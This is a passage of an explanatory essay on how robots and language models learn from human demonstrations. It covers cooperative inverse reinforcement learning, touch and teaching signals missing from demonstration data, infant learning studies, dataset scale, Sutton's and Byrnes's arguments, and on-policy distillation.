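A robot could also ask people which of two outcomes they prefer. Gleave and Toyer note that this can settle questions that demonstrations leave open, although it demands more of the person. In theory the argument still applies, because speech is behaviour too, and someone who planned as badly as possible might say the opposite of what she meant. In practice, it is much safer to assume that people usually mean what they say than to assume that every movement serves their goals.

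How a person reaches a decision would also be evidence of their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and believe she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites in this game but lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she had, provided the reader knew what its variables stood for. Signals from a human brain would need to be interpreted in the same way.

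### Why a teacher shouldn't act like an expert

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator does a task as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that this is a poor way to teach. Making a cup of coffee efficiently doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

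"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes teaching as a game in which the person and the robot both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. If the person wants coffee, the robot therefore learns to get it for her rather than for itself. She has a reason to teach because she benefits when the robot learns what she wants.

In their worked example, the person and the robot make office supplies. The reward is

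θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the expert slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, her own turn is worth 0.02 points less, but the robot learns that she values both and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, a gain of 4.1.

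Her best choice is the one with the largest total. Two staples followed by the robot's 90 are worth 92(1 − θ), and an even split on both turns is worth 51. These are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each when θ is between these values, while an expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. When a teacher visited several areas, the robot estimated the reward better and performed better. This held across 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot learned most from the teacher when it modelled her as fairly good but not perfect. If it modelled her as acting randomly, it could learn nothing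 from her actions, and if it modelled her as perfect, many different rewards predicted the same path.

The people in these tests were simulated, and the best solution requires the person and the robot to agree on their strategies in advance. A robot that mistakes a lesson for ordinary behaviour could draw the wrong conclusion, for example that the teacher likes wandering between areas. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games, which also works when the person isn't fully rational. In their larger problems, the best strategy for the person still involved teaching, and the robot did better when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching. Parents also adjust their actions to teach, for example by leaving a lid partly open for a child, which they wouldn't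 do when opening the jar for themselves.

### Rewards from large models

Language model developers often train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that these comparisons can be expensive and inconsistent, and describes research that instead infers the reward from examples of expert answers.

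*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that ordinary training on expert answers already does this implicitly. The reason is clearest in a formula that Cao and colleagues prove. If a demonstrator follows the policy π, every reward that explains it has the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v gives each state any number we like. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each token is simply its log-probability, divided by β. *Beyond Imitation* extracts a reward for every token from the trained model, measures it against a baseline, and uses it for further training by RL. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a fairly accurate policy gives an even more reliable estimate of the reward.

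The extracted reward is useful because it scores each token, whereas many rewards score only the finished answer. But it resembles the second absurd explanation, in which the demonstrator wants to do exactly what she does. If the experts share a bad habit, this reward will favour it.

*GRACE* (2025) has a language model write the reward as computer code after seeing expert demonstrations, then improves the code through a process modelled on evolution. The rewards were highly accurate and worked well on data the system had not used. When the system learned several tasks, it built a library of reusable reward functions. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) keeps the reward inside a model that takes images and text, and uses demonstrations to improve the prompt that tells the model how to judge.

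People can read code, so an engineer might notice that a program gives points for turning the lid rather than for opening the jar. This mistake would be hard to spot in a neural network. Accuracy on new data is weaker evidence that the program rewards the right goal, because if all the new jars have screw tops too, both rewards will be accurate. A better test would be to train a robot on the inferred reward and give it a clip-top jar.

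Language models may also help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. They are trained on a lot of text in which people explain what others wanted and what mistakes they made, so they may have learned many of the assumptions people share. They will also have learned people's disagreements, and a reward they write may reflect what people usually want more than what a particular demonstrator wanted.

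## What demonstration data leave out

A robot can copy a movement or infer a goal only from what its recordings contain. A woman opening a tight jar feels the lid under her fingers, knows why she wants it open and remembers jars that slipped. A child beside her can ask what she is doing and then try the lid. Most of this is missing from demonstration datasets, though researchers have begun to add some of it.

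### Touch and the sense of one's own limbs

People rely on touch even when they can see what they are doing. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes experiments in which people handled objects with anaesthetised fingertips. They could see their hands and could still pick up some objects, but they squeezed too hard and dropped others.

A gentle grip on a lid can look the same on video as a hard one, because the forces from the thumb and finger cancel. The lid stays still whether each pushes with 5 newtons or 20.

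*OSMO* (Yin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a glove with 12 sensors that measure pressure and sideways force. A person wore it while wiping marks off a whiteboard for about two hours. The robot learned only from these recordings, and its hand then wore the same glove. It often pressed too lightly or lost its hold on the sponge without touch data, but these failures disappeared when the data were included.

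Other projects collected touch data in other ways. *DexTac* (2026) trained a robot hand to operate syringes. *NeuralTouch* (2025) had a robot open bottles with 15 different lids, using a touch controller trained by RL in simulation. *Ego2Contact* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put touch gloves on robot hands for four tasks, including removing a bottle cap and pouring with two hands.

| Source | Task | Without touch | With touch |
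|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Wiping a whiteboard (share of marks removed) | 56% | 72% |
| *DexTac* | Operating a syringe | 0% | 92% |
| *NeuralTouch* | Opening bottles | 40% | 56% |
| Yang and colleagues | Four tasks | 27.5% | 55% |

The whiteboard result comes from only 12 attempts per policy, and the attempts varied widely. The comparison by Yang and colleagues may overstate the benefit of touch, because they trained the "without touch" policy on readings of zero but gave it real readings during the test. The unfamiliar input could have made it perform worse.

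A success rate can also fail to reflect what touch contributes. In *GIFT*, Sarusi (2026) trained two policies to pick up a plastic cup and hold it, but only one received fingertip force data. Both succeeded in all 25 attempts. The policy with force data held the cup with about 1.2 newtons, and the other used about 2.55. The empty plastic cup survived both grips, but a more fragile object might not survive the stronger one.

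Sarusi's experiment also bears on proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are. A third policy received camera images but no information about the position of its fingers, and it failed to grasp the cup in all 15 attempts. The images hardly changed as the hand closed, so they didn't show how far the grasp had progressed. Human video provides only estimates of finger positions.

Richer touch data seems to help more than a simple contact signal. In *From Wearable Interfaces to Dexterous Policies*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task close to the child's jar, twisting a lid and lifting it off. A robot that received data only on whether each finger was touching something succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts. One that also received data on where on the fingertip the contact was, and how strong, succeeded in 11. That difference alone could be due to chance, but across six such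 comparisons success rose from 35% to 52%.

Their work also shows that a recording device can affect the demonstrations it records. People gave the demonstrations while wearing a mechanical frame on the hand. In the original design, the casing stuck out about 5.5 millimetres beyond the touch sensor, so it touched thin objects before the sensor did. Policies trained on demonstrations from a redesigned frame succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 39% for the original.

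Touch gloves are slow to deploy, so Yang and colleagues tried to predict touch from video. They trained a network on recordings of people wearing the gloves, then adapted it to robot hands with further paired recordings. When the network filled in the missing touch data for robot demonstrations, the success rate on the four real tasks was 45%, between the rates without touch data and with measured touch.

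The method fails when the camera can't see where the hand touches the object. In a simulated task, a robot hand had to pull the cap off a pen while its fingers hid the points of contact. It succeeded 0% of the time without touch data, 1% with predicted touch data and 95% with true touch data.

The amount of touch data is growing. For *TouchScale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 hours of people handling objects while wearing gloves with 880 sensors each. Most earlier collections of this kind had fewer than 30 hours. Training on this data raised a robot's average success on four tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%. The comparison robot wasn't trained on any of the human recordings, including the images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of touch. Success rose from 30% with a fifth of the data to 57.5% with all of it.

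### Teaching signals

A parent showing a child how to open a jar will often catch the child's eye, point to the lid and name it. In 2002 Rebecca Brand and colleagues found that mothers also make larger, simpler and more repetitive movements when they show an object to a baby than when they show it to another adult.

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue in their theory of natural pedagogy that babies are prepared for this. Babies take certain signals to mean that someone is addressing them and is about to show them something worth learning. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three: eye contact, responses that alternate with the baby's own, and the sing-song speech adults use with infants.

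*Learning Process of Gaze Following* describes an early experiment that supported the theory. Six-month-olds looked where an adult looked if the adult had first made eye contact or spoken to them in that way, but not if an eye-catching animation had appeared over the adult's face. A later study found the same result in infants in Vanuatu, so the behavior doesn't depend entirely on Western parenting. Eye contact may also affect copying. *Social cognition* cites a version of the experiment in which infants learned to switch on a light with their heads. In that version, hardly any infants copied the act unless the adult had made eye contact first.

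In *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014), Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues suspected that eye contact gets babies to follow an adult's gaze simply because it is interesting. In one condition, an adult looked down and shivered before turning to an object, without ever looking at the baby. Six-month-olds followed her gaze just as they did after eye contact, but not when she looked down without shivering.

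This counts against the claim that young infants follow a gaze only when someone addresses them, but being addressed may still affect what they learn. *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy* tested that more directly by checking whether babies could learn from a flashing square that marked where an object would appear. The babies learned from it when a smiling face had spoken to them beforehand. A face that speaks is also interesting, so the experimenters included a comparison with two puppets talking to each other.

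Whether eye contact carries a special meaning or just makes the baby more alert, it directs attention to the right thing at the right moment. Someone who films herself working in a kitchen usually has no pupil, so her recording lacks this guidance. She doesn't slow down at the difficult part or hold the lid up to be seen, and she moves as quickly and economically as she can. By contrast, *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* cites research in which even three-year-olds demonstrate a game to help another child learn it.

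Naming is the easiest to recover, because developers can add captions afterwards, and detailed captions helped in *EgoStudy*. The simulated robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learned more from a person who was teaching than from one who was just doing the task well. Real robots have provided little comparable evidence, so it is hard to say how much a large collection of demonstrations made for teaching would help.

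### The demonstrator's reasons

Suppose a video shows a man stopping on his way to the fridge to move a chair. It doesn't show that he had meant to walk straight to the fridge until he noticed the chair in his way. Descriptions that people write afterwards tend to leave this out too.

For *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 50 volunteers to say each step of a household task aloud before doing it, and filmed 400 episodes with head-worn cameras. The volunteers also had to create unexpected obstacles for themselves, such as a bag in front of the fridge door, so that the recordings would include changes of plan.

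The team then used about 1,200 questions and answers from these recordings to train a model that takes images and text. Its average score on five kinds of multiple-choice question rose from 47% to 68%. When it had to choose the right action in a cluttered scene, its score rose from 32% to 75%. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the question format. The model only answered questions and did not control a robot.

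Spoken reasons are expensive to collect, so most projects have a model write the reasons instead. *EgoLAP* (2026) does this for recordings of human hands, instructing the model to explain the physical purpose of each movement. The model has only the recording as evidence, so its explanation is a guess. It may be a good guess about why a hand tilts a jug, but it can't include anything that only the demonstrator knew.

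*Thought Cloning* (2023) provided early evidence that learning from written thoughts as well as actions helps. An agent in a simulated grid world learned to produce a thought before each action, and it did better than one that learned from actions alone. The thoughts were artificial and matched the actions closely, a match that is hard to achieve with real recordings.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared different kinds of text in robot training. "Chain of thought" is the name for the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or acts. The starting success rate on a simulated benchmark was 19.0%, and the researchers added one kind of text at a time:

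| Text added to the training data | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| The overall plan | −0.8 |
| The current step | −0.6 |
| The reasoning behind the action | −1.0 |
| A description of the movement | +4.1 |

The losses are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that goals or reasons helped on their own. The text that helped described how the gripper should move, which the recorded actions already contained in another form. Combining several kinds of text and coordinates raised the rate by as much as 8.2 points, so a goal may help once something connects it to a movement.

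Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, studied why reasoning text helps. To test whether producing more tokens helps by giving the network more time to compute before it acts, they added meaningless tokens, which did not improve its performance. They also trained a network with reasoning text in only some of the examples, then had it act without writing any. In simulation, it did about as well as a network that wrote out its reasoning every time, and both succeeded in around 90% of attempts.

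Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training, where predicting the text makes the network represent things that matter for the task, such as where the carrot is. On a real robot, writing out the reasoning still gave the best results but made the robot about three times slower.

None of these control experiments used the demonstrators' own reasons for their actions. Testing a robot with a model's descriptions of what is visible can't establish whether the robot would benefit from knowing that someone moved a chair because it blocked the path.

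### Failures and recoveries

People learn about failure by making mistakes and by watching others make them. Demonstration datasets contain few failures because demonstrators are usually skilled and developers often delete bad demonstrations.

Suppose an experienced person opens a jar in 10 seconds, the lid slips once in 50 attempts, and each slip takes one second to correct. A thousand demonstrations contain 10,000 seconds of recording, of which 20 seconds, or 0.2%, show recovery from a slip. If the developers discard every attempt with a slip, the data contain no examples of recovery. A new robot might lose its grip in one attempt out of five and would need those examples.

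Behaviour cloning copies mistakes as readily as recoveries, so a dataset that includes every failure also needs some way to distinguish the two, such as the "positive" and "negative" labels in *π∗0.6*.

The robot must also be able to detect when something has gone wrong. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) describes a robot that learned to open drawers with and without a measure of the forces on its joints. Every failure began with a poor grasp of the handle. The policy with force information could detect a missed grasp from the lack of resistance as it pulled, and it went back to try again. It succeeded 93% of the time. The policy without force information couldn't recover from a missed grasp, but it did better at fitting a nut, where force mattered less.

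This makes it hard to treat the missing kinds of information as separate problems. For example, even many recordings of recoveries from failed grasps would be of little use to a robot that can't detect by touch that it has missed the handle.

### Looking, playing and asking

A person whose hand hides the lid will lean over to see it. *EgoReveal* (2026) aims to teach robots to do the same from head-camera recordings, by learning where the demonstrator looks as well as what the hands do. Head movements are a useful addition, but where people look depends on what they already know. Someone who has just put a lid down behind the jar reaches for it without searching, so a robot that copies her won't learn how to search. As with the tight and loose jars earlier, the demonstrator knows something that the recording doesn't show.

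In play, learners fill such gaps with what they learn from their own mistakes. Toddlers twist lids the wrong way long before they can open a jar, and they learn something about lids and about their hands from each attempt. Nobody could have recorded the most useful attempts in advance, because they depend on what a particular child already understands.

Children also learn by asking questions. In 2007 Michelle Chouinard analysed recorded conversations between four young children and adults and found that the children asked more than 100 questions an hour, most of them requests for information. A child who asks "why are you hitting it?" gets the fact she was missing, whereas a robot that trains on recordings gets the same recordings whatever it has failed to learn. DAgger is a narrow exception because it asks a person for corrections, but the person says only what to do, not why.

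### How much experience a child has

A robot might make up for missing kinds of information with a larger amount of what it does get. To see how large the datasets are by a child's standards, suppose a child is awake for 10 hours a day in its first year, 11 in its second and 12 in each of the next two. By its fourth birthday it has been awake for

(10 + 11 + 12 + 12) × 365 = 16,425 hours.

The human video for *EgoScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* already exceeds this:

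| Collection | Hours | Compared with a four-year-old's waking life |
|---|---|---|
| *TouchScale*, video with touch | 500 | 0.03 times |
| Robot data for π0 | 10,000 | 0.6 times |
| Human video for *EgoScale* | 20,854 | 1.3 times |
| Human video for *Open-HumanWAM* | 50,000 | 3 times |

A large language model trains on far more words than a child hears. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.25 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 89,000 years to read them. A child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 22 million by the age of four, so the model received roughly half a million times as many.

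Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases a well-known argument on a similar calculation in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train current models. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

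Goldberg sees problems with the obvious shortcuts. Simulations work well for flying and walking but are unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a glass fall. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thinks recovering precise movements from it is too hard. He proposes combining learning with conventional engineering so that robots can start useful work soon, then learning from the data they record on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels.

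The rate of collection has already changed. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a training-data company, had collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year, or over 11 years of recordings. At a constant 100,000 hours a year, reaching Goldberg's total would still take 8,760 years, but if the amount doubled every year, it would take about 13. The 100,000-year figure therefore describes the size of the gap but is a poor forecast of how long it will take to close.

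Robots also probably do not need as much training data as language models. Children learn to open jars with a tiny fraction of 100,000 years of experience, and robot developers can start from networks already trained on text and images. Goldberg may also have been too pessimistic about video, since rough estimates of hand positions have proved useful for training, although accurate ones work much better.

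Goldberg accepts that methods based on large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with the optimists about when. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and NVIDIA, who expect humanoid robots to do the work of surgeons or factory workers within a few years. Goldberg and Euchner return to the physical details that text and images don't supply, such as friction, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026). More hours of the same kind of video would not supply these details either.

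### The child's view without the child

Perhaps what children see gives them better information per hour. Researchers can test this by training models on video from infants' head-mounted cameras.

The best-known collection, SAYCam, follows three children from about 6 to 32 months of age. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that the families recorded about two hours a week and that one child, known as S, supplied 194 hours. By the assumptions above, S was awake for about 8,000 hours over that period, so the camera recorded around 2.4% of that time. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

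In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from S and transcripts of what people said to the child. The network learned to represent a picture and the words that went with it in similar ways. Given a word and four pictures from the same child's video, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is impressive for a network trained on less than 1% of the child's waking hours, with no built-in knowledge of words.

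The model did much worse with pictures of objects on a plain background, where it was correct about 35% of the time. It had learned what S's things looked like in S's home better than it had learned their general categories. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Brenden Lake used automatic transcription to repeat the work with all three children, so the original result wasn't peculiar to S.

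Ordinary family talk is difficult training data. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) removed very short clips, unreliable transcripts and speech that didn't seem to match the picture, which left only 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours. When a parent says "we'll see Grandma later" while the child looks at a spoon, a network has nothing in the picture to connect to the words. A child who knows who Grandma is can still use the sentence.

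Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that such models train so differently from children that they can't support conclusions about how children learn. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses part of this objection by training a network on the recordings in the order the child experienced them, instead of shuffling them as usual. The objection is weaker against the narrower conclusion that a child's view contains enough information to learn some words without special machinery for word learning.

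These experiments test recognition and language. The networks never output a movement, and the recordings don't contain the child's muscle commands or what its fingers felt. The experiments therefore can't show whether a child's view would be enough to learn to open a jar.

A 1963 experiment on kittens suggests that seeing might not be enough to learn to guide movement. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from daily sessions in pairs inside a striped drum. One kitten walked around, and bars and pulleys moved the other, which sat in a basket, in the same way. Both saw much the same stripes. Later, the kittens that had walked put out a paw when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided a drop. The kittens that had been carried did neither until they had spent some time moving around freely.

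A network trained on video from a head camera is like the passenger kitten, because its data include the shifts in the picture but not the movement commands that caused them. The experiment was small. The comparison also applies much less to words than to movement skills, since kittens need sight to guide their paws and naming a ball doesn't require that kind of control.

### More recording, or more practice

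Someone could in principle record any information the demonstrator had during the demonstration, even if the equipment were awkward. But more recording can't supply information that depends on the learner's body or gaps in knowledge.

| Missing information | What better recordings could add | What the learner has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | The forces the demonstrator used | The forces that work with its own fingers |
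| Teaching | Slower movements, pointing and names | Which part of the lesson it has misunderstood |
| Reasons | What the demonstrator was thinking | The answer to a question nobody thought to address |
| Failures | The demonstrator's slips and corrections | How it fails itself |
| Looking | Where the demonstrator looked | Where to look for what it doesn't know |

Even if instruments record a person's finger forces perfectly, a robot may fail by copying them, because its fingertips grip differently from skin. Suppose each finger must apply a turning force T of 4 newtons to a lid. The finger won't slip if T ≤ μN, where N is the force pressing it against the lid and μ is the coefficient of friction between them. If μ is 0.8 for a person's skin, pressing with 5 newtons is enough. If it is 0.4 for a robot's plastic fingertip, the robot needs 10 newtons and will slip if it copies the recorded 5.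 An engineer could measure μ for one lid, but it differs between wet, greasy and dusty lids, so the robot has to adjust its force as it turns them.

However, a robot can benefit from another robot's practice, unlike a child, who must learn the strength of her own grip. A company can copy a policy from one robot to thousands with the same body. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the final policies worked on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. Practice can therefore become another kind of recorded data for machines, as long as a robot with the right hands has done it.

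## Whether language models imitate in the way people do

A robot that learns by watching people has to translate their movements into movements of its own body. A language model doesn't have this problem, because its training text is made of the same tokens it produces. This makes text unusually good material for learning from people, but a model learns from it very differently from the way a child learns by watching an adult open a jar.

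### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a network learns to predict each token in a vast amount of text from the tokens before it. Suppose a web page contains the words "to open the jar, turn the lid to the left". When the network reaches "to the", training raises the probability it gives to "left". If a user's text later ends the same way, the network will probably output "left". The program then adds that token to the text, and the network predicts the next one.

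Foster and colleagues show that next-token prediction, the method used in pretraining, is behaviour cloning with the loss −log π(a|s), where each token is an action. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the network further on examples of good answers, works the same way. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both stages rely mainly on imitation and share some of the classic difficulties of behaviour cloning. One is compounding error. Some researchers have suspected that it is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction, but Foster and colleagues expect that it comes from imperfect learning instead.

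A language model learns to continue a text as its writer would, including any mistakes. After a page full of spelling errors, the most probable next word may be misspelled too.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks this is the wrong way to build an intelligent system. He explained why in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four premises:

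- **Infants learn by trying things.** They wave their hands and move their eyes, and nobody gives them a target for those movements.
- **Nature supplies no examples of desired behaviour.** An animal sees what follows what, and what its own actions lead to. It never gets a label for the action it should have taken.
- **Animals have no basic learning process called imitation.** They learn by prediction and by trial and error.
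- **Intelligence requires a goal.** Without one, no action is better than another. A system that mimics people has no goal of its own, so it can't find out whether what it said was right.

Sutton argues that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and he concludes that they start in the wrong place.

Patel replied with an example from Joseph Henrich's work on culture. To live on seals in the Arctic, a hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely. Nobody could work out all these steps alone, so young hunters have to start by imitating their elders before making small changes. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but called such learning "a small thing on top" of trial and error and prediction. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain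 what lets people go to the moon, which squirrels can't do. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which abilities matter most.

The evidence mostly supports Sutton for the first months of life. Researchers have not found reliable imitation in newborns, and babies learn a lot from their own movements. By 13 to 19 months, though, infants can learn how to hold a tool by watching an adult, so his premise doesn't describe childhood as a whole.

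The premise about examples is right if it refers to muscle commands. Sutton clarified in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound. But a learner can have a target without having the commands that reach it. A young songbird, for example, has to find the muscle commands for itself, but it can aim for the sound of the adult's song.

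Whether animals have a basic process of imitation depends on what "basic" means. Bumblebees and chimpanzees have learned skills from demonstrators that others of their species failed to invent, although they may not have copied anyone's movements. Heyes's theory partly supports Sutton, since it attributes the link between seeing and doing to ordinary associative learning. But an ability built from simpler processes can still be important, as reading is for the many people who learn most of their history from it.

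The premise about goals matters most for machines. Pretraining gives a network no goal beyond predicting text, but developers can add one later with RL. In Minecraft, RL achieved almost nothing from scratch and much more when it started from a cloned policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar case with a language model that searches for information. The model needed supervised fine-tuning before it produced any output well formed enough to be graded during RL.

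Sutton accepts that starting with human knowledge could work in principle, but he objects on historical grounds. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. His example in the interview is AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had used them. But a computer can easily play millions of games of Go and get an exact score at the end of each, which is possible for few tasks outside games and mathematics.

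About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and RL are continuous with each other. He compared human data to fossil fuel because its supply is limited, but it may still be a necessary step towards something that lasts.

Predicting a token resembles a very short RL task with a reward for matching the writer, but in behaviour cloning the network is given the right token immediately. In RL, if the network gives that token a probability of one in a million, it needs about a million guesses before it earns a reward.

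By 2026 Sutton had softened his position. He had earlier called language a "small veneer" on human intelligence, but now put it at "20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence and said that learning from others was extremely important. In the same conversation, Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, but objected that the network stops learning once people use it. This objection is easier to defend, because most models' weights (their adjustable numbers) stay fixed during use. Javed acknowledged exceptions, such as an autocomplete model that the company Cursor retrains on data from many users.

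### When a prediction becomes an action

Byrnes also thinks that language models learn very differently from people, but he reaches a different conclusion about the danger. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes pretraining as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". For example, the word "left" is an observation during training, because someone else wrote it, but it becomes an action when the model outputs it in use.

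In a person, predicting and acting are separate. A listener who expects the next word to be "left" predicts a sound. To say the word, she has to send commands to her tongue and larynx, and no simple rule turns the predicted sound into those commands.

Byrnes argues that watching therefore gives a person information but not, by itself, a reason to copy. If I see Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream, I learn where the queue leads. I join it only if I want ice cream or have another motive, such as wanting to fit in. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does. The motive may be unconscious, but Byrnes believes it always comes from the brain's reward signals. A pretrained model, by contrast, continues human text without any motive to imitate.

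Bandura's 1965 experiment fits this account, because the children who saw an adult punished for attacking a doll learned the acts but lacked a motive to perform them.

Automatic imitation is harder to explain. When people watch a finger move, the muscle that moves their own finger becomes more excitable. People also tend to copy facial expressions for no obvious reason. Byrnes could say that they have an unconscious motive, but it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this.

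Automatic imitation weakens Byrnes's claim that people copy only when they want to, but not his claim that people and language models imitate through different mechanisms. In people, automatic imitation is usually weak and only makes a matching movement a little easier, whereas a pretrained model's copying produces its entire output. People also seem to learn the link between seeing a movement and making it through experience of moving, since 90 minutes of practice with mismatched finger movements was enough to reverse it. A language model needs no such experience because its input and output use the same tokens.

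### How much ability comes from imitation

The language models that people use learn from rewards as well as by imitation. After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. They also use RL on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks the model's answers.

Byrnes nevertheless attributed about 99% of models' competent behaviour to imitation in 2025. To explain the figure, he gave a "somewhat-made-up" example of a model's chances of writing a difficult proof:

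| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| After RL from feedback | 1% | 10 times |
| After RL with checkable answers | 30% | 30 times |

The chance rises by about 49.5 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last, and pretraining accounts for 47 of them. That is 95% of the improvement, a little less than Byrnes's figure. In percentage points, however, pretraining accounts for only 0.1 of the final 30.

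Both calculations are correct. Counting powers of ten measures how far training has narrowed down all the texts the network could write, and much of that narrowing is just learning to produce sentences. Percentage points measure what a user would notice. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who needs a proof, unless they can check all the attempts.

Byrnes also points out that RL changes the network's weights much less than pretraining, and expects his estimate to become outdated if developers use enough RL. RL and pretraining already overlap. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), a model uses RL to develop its own reasoning about what comes next in an ordinary text, and the correct answer is what the writer actually wrote.

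### Can an imitator surpass its teachers?

*What Broke & Why* states the usual limit on imitation, which is that a model can at best match its demonstrator. But language models learn from many people, which can raise the limit. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question online get it right. A model that reproduces their answers in the same proportions is right 70% of the time, while one that always gives the most common answer is right every time. This doesn't help with questions where the most common answer is wrong.

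RL with checkable answers can go further, because a program can often check an answer that nobody knew how to find. In Byrnes's example, the pretrained model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. In 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which RL can then reinforce. At the untrained network's rate of 10⁻⁵⁰, no practical number of attempts would be enough. Imitation enables the model to succeed occasionally, and RL can then raise its success rate above that of the people it learned from.

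Another method, on-policy distillation, trains a student model on its own attempts with help from a teacher model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It is more useful for a beginner to have a teacher grade every move of the beginner's own games. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher grades each token by

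log π\*(a|s) − log π(a|s)

where π\* is the teacher's probability for that token and π is the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Like DAgger, the method provides guidance in situations that the learner has created. A person could hardly grade every token of millions of answers, but another network can.

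The student does best on this measure by matching the teacher exactly, so the basic method still has a limit. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found a way past it. They compare the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before training, and exaggerate the difference. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the new target is

log π = log π\* + (λ − 1)(log π\* − log π_ref)

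Suppose there are two possible tokens. The reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.8. The student's target is 0.8 if λ is 1 and 0.85 if λ is 1.25, which is slightly further from the reference model than the teacher is.

In one experiment, the teachers were copies of the student that RL had turned into specialists in particular subjects. A single student trained with the exaggerated target did better than all of the specialists, but it did so by extending improvements that RL had already made.

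*D²-OPD* (2026) shows that the exaggeration can also make the student favour tokens that the teacher rarely predicts. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 1% and the reference model gives it 0.001%, a λ of 1.25 raises the student's target to about 5%. To prevent this, the paper limits how far the target can move from the teacher's probabilities.

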